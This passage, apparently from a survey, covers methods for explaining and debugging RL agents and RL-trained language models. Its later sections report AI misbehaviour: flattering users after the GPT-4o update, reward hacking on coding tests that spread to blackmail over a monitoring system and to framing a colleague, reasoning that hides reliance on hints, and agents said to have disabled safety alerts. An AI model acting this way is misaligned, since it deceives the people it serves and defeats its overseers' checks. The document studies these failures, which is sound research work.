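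That can be hard to foresee. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward had not distinguished between colour and shape. In a third game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It had trained with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

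The agent's value estimates may not reveal its goal either. These agents had an actor that chose actions and a critic that estimated the return. In CoinRun, the actor learned to move right, while the critic learned to value a particular location. A developer who relied on the critic for an explanation could therefore get the actor's goal wrong.

### Checking the training run

Some tools look for faults without explaining the policy. Nikanjam and colleagues built one called DRLinter, which checks a program's code without running it. On 21 faulty programs, it found 75% of the faults and raised no false alarms.

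Bouchoucha and colleagues' tool, RLExplorer, monitors the training run instead. It records quantities such as rewards, actions and network weights, and checks whether they develop as they normally would. For example, random exploration should decline gradually, so RLExplorer warns the developer if it drops too fast. It also checks whether the agent keeps repeating the same actions, or is still stuck at a low reward in the last fifth of training. Each warning includes likely causes and suggested remedies.

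Bouchoucha and colleagues first tested RLExplorer on faulty programs from Stack Overflow. Out of 426 posts, they could use only 11, which contained 12 faults. The tool's diagnosis matched the accepted answer for 10 of the 12 (83%). It missed an incorrect calculation of the discounted reward, for which it warned that the agent's reward was too low but did not identify the cause, and one other fault. Running RLExplorer made training take about 16% longer.

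This result is promising, but the sample was small and easy, since nine of the 11 programs were for CartPole. The tool also raised additional warnings. Bouchoucha and colleagues judged that most of these related to the main fault, but they could not measure the false alarm rate. Larger tests should now be possible because Shah, Rahman and Khomh (2026), in *AIFaultBench*, collected 770 real bugs from AI software, including RL programs, and reproduced 652 of them.

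In a second test, 15 people who work with deep RL looked for five faults in a CartPole program. They had 15 minutes to search by hand and then 10 minutes with RLExplorer. On average they diagnosed 0.87 faults by hand and 3.13 with the tool. Six of the 15 found none by hand, even though the researchers had marked where the faults were.

The comparison favours the tool in two ways. Everyone searched by hand before using RLExplorer, so they already knew the program better when they turned to it, and no control group kept searching by hand for another 10 minutes. The faults also suited the tool. One was a random exploration rate that fell too fast, which one of the tool's checks is designed to detect. The difference is large enough that RLExplorer probably did help, but 3.6 is not a figure to expect for faults in general.

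In the treasure example, RLExplorer could warn that the agent was stuck at a low reward, provided the developer had specified that 10 was possible. The developer would then know there was a fault, but would still have to work out which of the four it was. In CoinRun, the tool would have little to report because training went normally. To discover that the agent's goal was to go right, a developer would have to test it on unfamiliar levels or examine the policy itself. Researchers have used faulty agents to test whether explanation methods help with this.

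## Do explanations help developers find and repair faults?

RLExplorer would detect little wrong with the CoinRun agent that learned to move right, because its training went normally. To notice such a fault, a developer has to find out what the agent's choices depend on, and explanation methods are designed to show this. Developers do use these methods, but it is harder to show that explanations help them repair agents.

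### Who uses explanations?

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations, some of which already used explanations of their models. The engineers who had built the models were the most common readers of these explanations, and mostly used them to check a model before releasing it. The people affected by the model's decisions rarely saw the explanations. Five of the eight uses listed in the paper were for engineers, and the other three were for staff such as loan officers and content moderators.

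About 20 of the people interviewed were data scientists who did not yet use explanations. Most said they struggled to work out why a model performed badly on certain inputs, and some hoped explanations would help them "narrow down where things are broken".

These interviews covered machine learning in general. For *Decisions that Explain Themselves*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022) interviewed 10 people who worked with RL and often used explanation methods. One was developing a self-driving car that kept colliding with other cars on roundabouts. The explanations suggested that the agent mistook roundabouts for intersections and could not find the traffic lights, so the team designed a separate module for roundabouts. Another had added a saliency map to a StarCraft II agent and saw that the agent focused on useless background. This developer suspected a misleading reward and changed the algorithm,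 which solved the problem.

Both stories describe what explanations are supposed to do, but they are recollections from people who had chosen to use these methods. In the first, the developers already knew that the car failed on roundabouts, and they might have built the same module without knowing why it failed.

The same group also complained about some explanations. One developer fitted a decision tree to a game-playing policy and got useless explanations like "Unit A attacks because it sees Unit B". Another used a system that had learned to write explanations from human-written examples. It produced the explanation that a car had accelerated because the next traffic light was about to turn green. The developer did not believe that the policy could reason like this, and suspected that the road went downhill. A developer who believed the explanation would have looked for faults in the wrong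 place.

### What Pong agents look at

In the video game Pong, two players each move a paddle up and down to hit a ball past the other. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, trained an agent that beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. After watching it play, they thought the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top.

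They then made saliency maps, scoring each patch of the screen by how much blurring it changed the network's output:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \rVert^2$$

Here, I is the original screen, I′ is the screen with the blurred patch, and π_u is the list of scores that the network converts into action probabilities. Suppose the scores for "up", "down" and "stay" are 2, 1 and 0.5. If blurring the ball changes them to 1.9, 1.1 and 0.5, the ball's saliency is 0.01. If blurring the agent's paddle changes them to 0.5, 2 and 0.5, the paddle's saliency is about 1.6.

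As the ball approached, the map marked little besides the agent's own paddle, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works because the ball and the opponent always respond in the same way. If so, the agent is overfitted to one opponent and would probably do badly against another. The map alone doesn't establish this, but it suggests an easy test, which is to change how the opponent moves and see whether the kill shot still works.

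In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found a different weakness in Pong agents and tested it. They built agents whose decisions a person can follow. These agents take a list of the objects on the screen and calculate relations between them, such as distances and speeds. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these relations, and the researchers then fit a decision tree to the network.

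In Pong, the tree chose its action from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers understood this seemingly absurd strategy when they noticed that the opponent always follows the ball with a small delay. The heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball are more than 99% correlated, so an agent can play well by copying its opponent.

The researchers then made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. The scores of both their own agents and ordinary agents that learn from pixels fell to the level of random play. Saliency maps had not revealed this weakness. For the ordinary agents, they marked the ball and both paddles, as a developer would hope. A mark on the ball shows that the ball has some influence on the agent's choice, but not that the agent could manage without seeing the opponent.

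Delfosse and colleagues repaired the fault by removing the opponent from the list of objects their agents could use. The resulting agents could play both versions of the game. An ordinary agent has no such list, so its developer would have to change the training instead, perhaps by hiding the opponent in some of the games.

A developer could have found this fault without the explanation. The decisive evidence came from hiding the opponent, and hiding each of Pong's three moving objects in turn takes only three tests. But a game with dozens of objects has far more relations than anyone could test one by one, and a readable tree shows which to try first.

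Delfosse and colleagues also repaired an agent for Kangaroo, a game in which a mother kangaroo has to climb to the top floor to rescue her child. The agent stayed at the bottom and punched monkeys, which earned more points. They added an extra reward for getting closer to the child, and the agent then completed the level. The explanation was hardly necessary here, because anyone watching the agent play could see that it never tried to climb.

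### Do saliency maps survive a test?

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often open a tunnel at one side, so the ball gets behind the wall and destroys many bricks from above. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, but this alone does not show that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested this by mirroring the wall so that the tunnel appeared on the other side. If the agent aims at tunnels, the map should mark the new tunnel much as it marked the original. It did not, even when they also mirrored the ball and the paddle.

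They also reviewed 90 papers by other researchers and found 46 claims about agents that relied on saliency maps, in 11 of the papers. In all 46, the researchers took the marked areas to show what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they went on to explain its behaviour. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence. Some would be very hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

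Part of the problem is that the maps are made by blurring patches of the screen. Blurring changes the picture but not the game, and produces a screen the game would never show, so the network's response may be poor evidence of how it plays. Atrey and colleagues therefore change the game, for example by moving the bricks, and use the screen it then produces. They also recommend that researchers state which objects the map marks, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour should result, so that others can check whether the behaviour occurs.

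They conclude that saliency maps are good for exploring an agent but not for explaining it. The maps could still help with debugging, since a developer needs ideas about what might be wrong and can test them afterwards.

A defender of saliency maps could go further and say that the map of the mirrored wall may have been accurate. In the Breakout games that Greydanus and colleagues describe, the agent's value estimates came to depend on the far left of the wall, where the agent was about to dig its tunnel. An agent that always tunnels on the left may never have learned anything about tunnels on the right. In that case the maps of the two tunnels should differ, and the mistake was to conclude from one tunnel that the agent aims at tunnels in general. A developer would want to know about this gap in the agent's learning, but would discover it only by mirroring the wall, not from the original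 map.

### Searching for planted faults

Researchers can test whether explanations help by planting a fault and counting how many people find it. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* describes one such experiment by Olson and colleagues (2021). They masked the pixels that showed an agent the position of its own ship in the game Space Invaders. Counterfactual frames raised the share of non-experts who identified the fault from 57% to 90%.

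This is a large improvement, but the method suited the fault. Counterfactual frames are designed to show which parts of the screen affect the agent's choices, and the fault was that the agent could not observe something. Counterfactual frames would probably be less useful for finding a discount factor that is too low, because the agent would observe everything but give too little weight to distant rewards.

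Wu and colleagues planted faults in a simulated self-driving task by overriding the agent's decision at 10 moments. Seven developers then looked for abnormal decisions using LangXRL, a system that removes one object at a time from what the agent observes and measures how much the agent's action probabilities change. LangXRL uses the results to write a one-sentence explanation, for example that the agent saw a pedestrian moving to the right and braked to avoid them. The developers found the planted faults in 61 of 70 cases (87.1%), compared with 66.2% when they used an older method that imitates explanations written by people. They also reported 33 other decisions, and other RL practitioners agreed that 27 of these were abnormal.

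The comparison has two weaknesses. LangXRL came with an interactive display in which developers could change what the agent had observed and see how it reacted, while the older method came as plain text, so the display may account for much of the difference. Also, no developers looked for faults without an explanation, so the experiment can't show how many of the faults they would have found just by watching the agent.

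The planted faults were also unlike most real ones. The researchers had overridden the agent, so its policy had not chosen the abnormal actions, and an explanation based on the policy might not fit them. Such a mismatch is a strong hint that something is wrong, but when the policy itself is at fault, the explanation and the action will usually agree.

### Asking to see particular situations

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2024) lets people choose which parts of an agent's behaviour to watch. A person might use drop-down menus to ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. The system translates the request into a logical formula, searches a library of recorded driving and plays the clips that match.

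To create a fault, the researchers combined two policies. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 with another car below it on the screen, and then switched to a policy that tried to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students had to work out what triggered the change. They watched two clips of the fault and made a guess. Eight then checked their guesses using ASQ-IT, and five used a fixed series of 40 clips selected by a version of HIGHLIGHTS.

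| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | Fixed clips (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First guesses included the exact trigger | 2 | 4 |
| Final answer was the exact trigger | 4 | 1 |
| Average number of clips watched while checking | 30 | 47 |

The group with fixed clips made better first guesses than the ASQ-IT group but gave worse final answers. Three of them replaced the correct trigger with a vaguer one. To check whether the lane matters, for instance, a person needs to see the car next to another one in lanes 1, 3 and 4, and the five people with fixed clips could not ask for such clips. People using ASQ-IT could ask for them, and six of the eight revised their first guess.

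Amitai and colleagues see a clear advantage for ASQ-IT, but the groups were far too small to establish one with confidence. If one more person with fixed clips had kept the correct answer, the success rates would have been 50% and 40%. A researcher also sat with each participant and encouraged them to think aloud, which may have made everyone more careful than they would be at work.

ASQ-IT shows only what the agent did and nothing about its network, like the video that worked best when lay users had to identify an agent's goal. It is useful mainly for testing a guess, so it could complement a saliency map, which is better at suggesting one. But it can only play clips of situations in its library. If an agent has never met a coin in the middle of a level, the library will have no clips of it ignoring one.

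### Letting players repair an agent

Developers must repair faults as well as find them. For *Interactive Explanations*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) asked 13 people who were not RL experts to repair an agent that played a clone of Super Mario Bros. Eight of them had a background in computer science. The researchers designed a level in which the agent failed at three points. At one, it ran into enemies whenever coins were above it. At another, it jumped in circles forever in front of a trapped enemy.

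A person could pause the game and ask why the agent had chosen an action, or why it had not chosen a different one. The answer named the features of the situation that mattered most, how safe the action was and what the agent was trying to achieve, for example:

> Because there is air ahead and the enemy is far away, running right is safe. My plan is to run right in order to make progress.

(The original wording uses the names of variables.) The person could then edit this answer by choosing other features, a better action and a new goal, such as jumping right to kill the enemy. The system trained the agent briefly in a small environment that matched the description, with the new goal as its only reward. It then applied what the agent had learned to every situation with the same features. This took 5 to 30 seconds.

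Participants took 24.67 minutes on average to repair the three faults, and 12 of the 13 got the agent to the end of the level. For comparison, the researchers tried to repair the agent in the usual way, by changing its reward function. They trained eight new agents, which took three to seven hours each. Two of these still had all three faults, and the other six had only the one with the coins.

This shows that non-experts can repair an agent quickly with the right tool, but not that the explanations were the reason. No group used the editing form without first asking for explanations. All 13 participants had played Super Mario Bros., so they could see for themselves that running into an enemy is a mistake and that jumping would be better. When the researchers asked which parts were most useful, most participants named the fields for the best action and goal, and only one named the comparison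 with the agent's second-best action.

The tool also depended on a lot of preparation. The researchers had described the game using a short list of features with plain meanings, such as whether a cliff is near. Five of the 13 participants could not make all the changes they wanted, partly because the features did not cover some of those changes.

### Repairing a policy without retraining it

*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) introduces LEGIBLE, a method that uses an explanation of a policy directly to repair it. LEGIBLE first runs the policy for 600 episodes and extracts simple rules that describe what the policy does or avoids. One rule from a Pac-Man agent was, in effect, "don't go north if there is a wall and no food to the north."

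This rule is sensible and should hold for the other three directions too. A developer tells the program about such symmetries, and it generates the matching rules for east, south and west. It then runs the policy again and enforces all four rules. Whenever a rule forbids an action, the program sets that action's Q-value to minus infinity, so the agent takes its next-best choice. If the agent now earns significantly more reward, it had probably learned the rule for some situations but not for others. Here, the agent avoided walls to the north but still wasted moves on walls in other directions.

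Finally, the program combines the sets of rules that help. Tappler and colleagues tried this on six Pac-Man levels and five driving tasks, with five policies for each. These are the average rewards for four of the 11:

| Task | Original policy | Trained for twice as long | Original policy with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, full-size level | 1,590.5 | 1,552.4 | 2,013.6 |
| Driving on a fast highway | 48.1 | 74.3 | 193.8 |
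| Driving on a roundabout | 361.0 | 499.0 | 777.2 |
| Driving across an intersection | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |

The rules helped more than further training in all 11 tasks, although the gain at the intersection was small. They do not change the network, so the weakness returns if a developer removes them.

It is less clear how much the gains depend on explaining the policy. To test this, Tappler and colleagues generated random rules of similar length, using values from the extracted rules. The random rules exposed weaknesses less often than the rules based on symmetry in eight of the 11 tasks, but more often in three driving tasks. When cars had to merge onto a highway, for example, 24% of the random sets revealed a weakness, compared with 16% of the symmetry-based sets. A rule can therefore improve a policy without describing anything the policy has learned. With an extracted rule, though,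 the developer can see what the agent knew and where it failed to apply it.

LEGIBLE also uses the reward to evaluate its repairs. If the reward is wrong, as it was in Kangaroo, rules that pass the test may make the agent better at punching monkeys rather than at the intended task.

### A benchmark for repairs

These studies used different agents, faults and measures, so they can't show which explanation method helps most. Several also don't show how people would have done with no explanation. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* proposes a benchmark called EvalXRL that would address both problems.

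In each trial, a language model that writes code receives a deliberately broken agent and one explanation method, such as saliency maps or reward decomposition. It can read the program, run experiments, use the method as often as its budget allows, and retrain the agent. It never has to say what the fault was. The benchmark only measures how well the repaired agent performs:

$$\text{repair score} = \frac{P_{\text{repaired}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{broken}}}$$

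P is the agent's performance on the task, and "clean" refers to an agent that never had the fault. The main score cannot go below 0 or above 1. If P is 1 for the broken agent, 9 for the clean agent and 7 for the repaired agent, the repair score is 0.75.

Two controls make this number easier to interpret. In the first, the coding model has no explanation method and must rely on the program and its own experiments. If it scores 0.6, the explanation method in the example adds only 0.15. In the second, which the paper calls a "cheat oracle", the coding model reads a plain description of the fault. If it then scores 0.9, the missing 0.1 reflects the difficulty of repairing a known fault.

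The first control will be hard to beat for some faults. For example, a coding model could find one of the planned faults, the discount factor of 0.3 from the treasure example, by reading the settings. Explanations may help more when the program contains no mistake. The plans include an agent that learned to cool a data centre in summer but must do so in winter, and one that learned to control traffic lights on quiet roads but must handle rush hour.

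The paper predicts that at least one explanation method will make developers worse at repairing at least one fault. An explanation can describe a symptom correctly but mislead the developer about its cause. Suppose the discount factor in the treasure example is fine, but the network ends in a sigmoid. An explanation based on Q-values would correctly show that the agent values both treasures about equally, but a developer might then spend hours on the reward function instead of checking the network.

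EvalXRL is only a design so far. The paper leaves the first trial run to a follow-up and discusses several difficulties. A coding model may read a table of numbers easily but get little from a picture that would help a person, so its scores may not apply to human developers. They would still be relevant to the growing amount of debugging that coding models do themselves. A method's score will also depend on how well its documentation is written. And a coding model may recognise a well-known fault from its training data without investigating, so the researchers plan to include combinations of faults that it can't have seen before.

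## Do the same reasons apply to language models trained with RL?

The coding models that would repair broken agents in EvalXRL are trained partly with RL. A language model writes by choosing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It learns most of what it knows by predicting existing text, and companies then use RL to shape its answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure for ChatGPT. OpenAI gives the model a prompt, rates its responses using several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make higher-rated responses more likely.

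When a language model is trained with RL, the model is the policy. Its observation is the text so far and its action is the next token, but the reward usually comes only after a whole answer or a completed task. Some rewards are learned, for example by training a second model to predict which answers people will like. Others are programmed, for example by running tests on code the model has written.

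Of the four parts of the pipeline, reward design changes most, because developers have to score open-ended writing or build thousands of tasks that a program can mark. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a training run in which developers made 305 fixes across 114 repositories of training tasks. Some tasks leaked the answer, and others were impossible because part of the task was missing. The developers had audited the tasks beforehand but kept finding faults by examining what the agents did in training.

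The training algorithm changes less in principle, but developers usually split it between two programs, and this split causes a fault described below. Encoding observations mostly means choosing what text to include. The network architecture is largely fixed before RL begins.

### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The problem was clear by Sunday the 27th, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

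The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. An honest reply scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If user feedback has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the honest reply earns 8 − 3w and the flattering one 6 + 3w. Flattery wins once w is above one third. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI did not publish its weights.)

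OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, but none measured flattery. The company also tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but that trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, so it had the same weakness as the new reward. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users.

A simple test for flattery would probably have caught this fault without any explanation of the network. But OpenAI needed to know which change was responsible to repair it properly. OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment and says that each change "may have played a part". Retraining the model without the new signal would be a stronger test, but OpenAI does not report doing this in its account.

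### When cheating on code affects everything else

The flattery at least resembled the behaviour that was rewarded, but reward hacking in language models can also lead to misbehaviour that seems unrelated to the task.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a language model on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so the model had to cheat to pass them. The prompt included hints about how to cheat. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in unrelated situations. One situation let it blackmail someone to stop the introduction of a system for monitoring it, and another let it frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. The model's behavior in these situations did not get worse in runs where it never learned to cheat.

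A developer who saw only the attempted blackmail would have little reason to suspect that it came from training on programming tests. Earlier work at Anthropic found that misbehavior spread in the same way after training on the company's own coding tasks.

Jose and Stastny prevented the spread by stating in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but it otherwise behaved about as well as models that had not learned to cheat. This suggests that the effect depends on what the model associates with cheating, not just on the actions it learns. The remedy may not always work, since another group repeated the Anthropic study and found no measurable benefit from this change to the prompt.

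The researchers also tried to change the association in advance by training the model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as useful. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. But once it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had not been trained on the documents, so its statements about cheating were a poor guide to how further training would change it.

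### Two programs that disagree about the same model

To save time, developers normally use one program to generate a language model's answers and another to calculate the updates. Both load the same network, but they can give the same token different probabilities because they add numbers in different orders and computers round as they go. If you round each result to three significant figures, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 when you add from left to right, but to 101 when you add the two small numbers first.

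These differences can ruin training. In the main experiment in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), researchers trained a model twice, once with a standard generating program and once with one that matched the training program exactly. With the standard program, the average reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, and the score on competition maths problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With the matched program, both kept rising, to 0.753 and 0.534.

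A single token can be enough to make training fail. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports failures caused by tokens to which one program gave a probability above 0.4 and the other about 0.01. For the remaining tokens, the two probabilities differed by about 0.001. In a text of 1,000 tokens, one outlier would raise the average difference only from 0.001 to about 0.0014, so a developer who monitored the average could easily miss it.

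Explaining the model's answers would not reveal this fault. Developers can find it by comparing the two programs' probabilities token by token, much as Gou and Lu found silent faults by comparing records from both sides of a connection.

### Does a model's written reasoning explain its answer?

Many language models now write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. An agent that plays Ms Pac-Man produces no such text. If the chain of thought reliably described what led to the answer, other explanation methods would be much less necessary.

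RL does not guarantee that a language model's written reasoning accurately explains its answer. A reward for correct answers favours reasoning that leads to them, whether or not that reasoning mentions everything that influenced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote what looked like a normal calculation, but an analysis of the network showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

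In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) measured how often this sort of omission occurs. He gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted answer, apparently because of the hint. Another language model judged that the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models.

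The model's rate of acknowledging hints in its reasoning also varied by type of hint. It acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, 53.9% of those citing a Stanford professor, and 35.5% of those presented as an answer the model had given before.

These figures depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. A looser method, which accepted almost any mention of the professor, gave 97.3% instead of 53.9%. The reasoning seems to have often mentioned the professor's opinion but presented the answer as an independent conclusion. An earlier study by Chen and colleagues found an overall rate of 39% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 74.8% in Young's experiment. Young suggests that his more explicit hints may explain part of the difference.

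People who read only the final answer learn even less. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young interprets this as the models suppressing what they had recognised, but the hint may be missing simply because a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning.

The results are more worrying for developers who hope to catch reward hacking by reading a model's reasoning. Young cites Chen and colleagues, who found that when models learned through RL to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned the hints in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

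The case for trusting a model's written reasoning is stronger when the model needs that reasoning to do the task. For example, a model that can't multiply two long numbers in one step has to write down the intermediate results. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful in such cases, but also notes that models sometimes continue to reason long after they have settled on an answer.

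### Changing the question to find the cause

Planted hints are artificial, and researchers know in advance what to look for. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied odd behaviour that arose without such hints, mostly in response to real users' prompts. An AI investigator found an unexpected response, guessed at its cause, edited the prompt and checked whether the behaviour changed.

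For example, Gemma-3-27B was given a short program that picks a random whole number from 2 to 11, and it gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed the program's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The misleading names were evidently a major cause. This counterfactual explanation required neither access to the network nor trust in the model's descriptions of itself. A full investigation cost about one or two dollars.

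The researchers also trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved considerably, but a different model trained on the same data predicted just as well. There was no sign that a model had special access to the causes of its own behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues ran their investigator on models that write out their reasoning, and again found cases where the reasoning left out causes of the behaviour. Such omissions therefore also occur without a planted hint.

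### Searching for a hidden objective

Models are hardest to explain when they have learned to conceal what they are doing. Marks and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a language model to exploit known flaws in a reward model, a program that scores answers, and not to reveal this objective. Four teams that did not know the objective then tried to discover it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams succeeded. However, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data, and that the team without this access failed. An outside auditor would often lack this access too.

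Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale, using an AI investigator and 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests. The investigator could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if one was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone, and 58.0% of the time, its best result, with a tool that generated many openings for the model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

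Tools for reading or altering the network's internal activity helped with some models but made the investigator less successful with others. One tool meant to make models more honest reduced the success rate to 22.3%, because it led them to confess falsely to misbehaviour, which the investigator then pursued.

Some tools also worked well when tested alone but did not help the investigator. In one case, a tool linked a model's internal activity to the input and output formats of programming contests. This was a good clue, because the model's hidden behaviour was to fake solutions by writing the expected test results into the code. But the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and programming and missed the behaviour. In other cases, the investigator hardly used the tool. So a method can produce accurate information and still fail as an explanation, because its audience can't use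 the information to ask the right question.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's own explanations help an investigator. They trained 720 small models to use a hidden rule to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. Some models learned to give the true rule as their reason, some to give a false rule, and some to give no reason. An AI investigator saw ten of each model's decisions, sometimes with extra information, and had to predict others. The table shows the percentage it predicted correctly.

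| What the investigator saw besides ten decisions | Models trained to give no reason | True reason | False reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Estimated influence of each fact (relevance patching) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Labelled features of the network's activity (sparse autoencoder) | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |

True explanations raised accuracy by 8.8 points, and false ones lowered it by 1.9. On these figures, using the models' explanations would raise accuracy on average even if only a fifth of the models gave true ones. But an auditor looking for a concealed objective is mainly interested in models whose explanations are false. For those models, the most useful tool was relevance patching, which is similar to a saliency map, but it raised accuracy by only 3.7 points.

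Planted behaviours may also be too easy to find. Karvonen and colleagues point out that training a behaviour into a model can leave traces in the network that stand out because they are unrelated to the prompt. On naturally occurring behaviour, none of the three tools they tested for reading internal activity improved an AI's predictions. The tools' output usually described both the cause and the behaviour, but one tool's output connected the two for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

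Real audits have missed serious problems too. After investigating cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and that it could not identify a single root cause.

### Which reasons grow stronger?

Developers have a stronger reason to seek explanations when the agent is a language model. Engineers can simulate most of the situations a hot-water controller will face, but nobody can list everything people will ask a language model to do. When a fault in one task affects behaviour in others, testing each task separately isn't enough, and developers need to know what the model has learned. So far they have found the causes of faults mostly by examining rewards and training records or by editing prompts, and much less often by examining the network itself.

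Accountability also becomes more pressing, because companies may be unable to explain what their agents do. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for some of its agents' misbehaviour, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Admits Its AI Agents Disabled Internal Safety Alerts*. When a model writes out its reasoning, companies may be tempted to present that text as the explanation. Suppose an employer uses a language model to reject job applicants, and one file contains a manager's note saying "not a good fit". The model might reject the applicant because of the note but discuss only the applicant's experience in its reasoning. Under the GDPR the employer must explain the principles it actually applied, so handing over this text could break the law. It would be safer to run the same model on the file many times, with and without the note, and compare the decisions.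 To do this, the employer needs a record of the full prompt and the model version.

Checking a language model for fairness still requires comparing results across groups, but prompts make it easy to check individual decisions, for example by changing an applicant's name and seeing whether the answer changes. Reading the model's stated reasons is a poor substitute for this test, since they can omit the name just as they omitted the hints.

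The user's reason for wanting explanations changes most. People who watched an agent play Ms Pac-Man had no explanation unless researchers supplied one, but anyone can ask ChatGPT for its reasons and get a fluent reply. The difficulty now is knowing when to believe that reply. Companies could make this worse by training models on users' ratings of the models' explanations. As the flattery update showed, a model trained on approval may learn to please people, and users often can't tell a satisfying explanation from a true one.

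## Could testing, verification or a simpler policy replace explanation?

If people can't tell a true explanation from a merely satisfying one, the effort that goes into explaining agents may be more useful elsewhere. A hospital could test whether patients do better with the agent, an engineer could prove that the agent never takes certain actions, or a developer could replace the neural network with a policy short enough to read. Each approach has serious defenders, and some critics think it was a mistake to demand explanations at all.

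### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is certain why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors use these drugs because they have evidence that patients get better.

Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because of a theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Some critics call it a "lethal prejudice" for a hospital to choose a less accurate AI system because its staff can follow the reasoning, arguing that the choice harms patients.

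But a policy is harder to test than a drug. A drug trial tests one substance for a stated use, while the AI Clinician, which recommends doses for sepsis, has a separate recommendation for each of 750 states. If its advice doubled the risk of death from 20% to 40% in states that cover 1% of patients, overall mortality would rise by only 0.2 percentage points, which most trials would miss. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, suggests that opacity in medical AI is a problem insofar as it threatens a model's ability to work beyond the patients it was tested on and the quality of the decisions clinicians and machines make together.

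Testing can also reveal a problem too late to prevent harm. One neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. This was accurate because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the predictions to decide who needed intensive care would have put them in danger. Testing the network on that exact decision, as defenders of testing recommend, would have exposed the problem, but some patients with asthma might have gone without intensive care during the test. Someone who saw what the network had learned could have avoided that risk.

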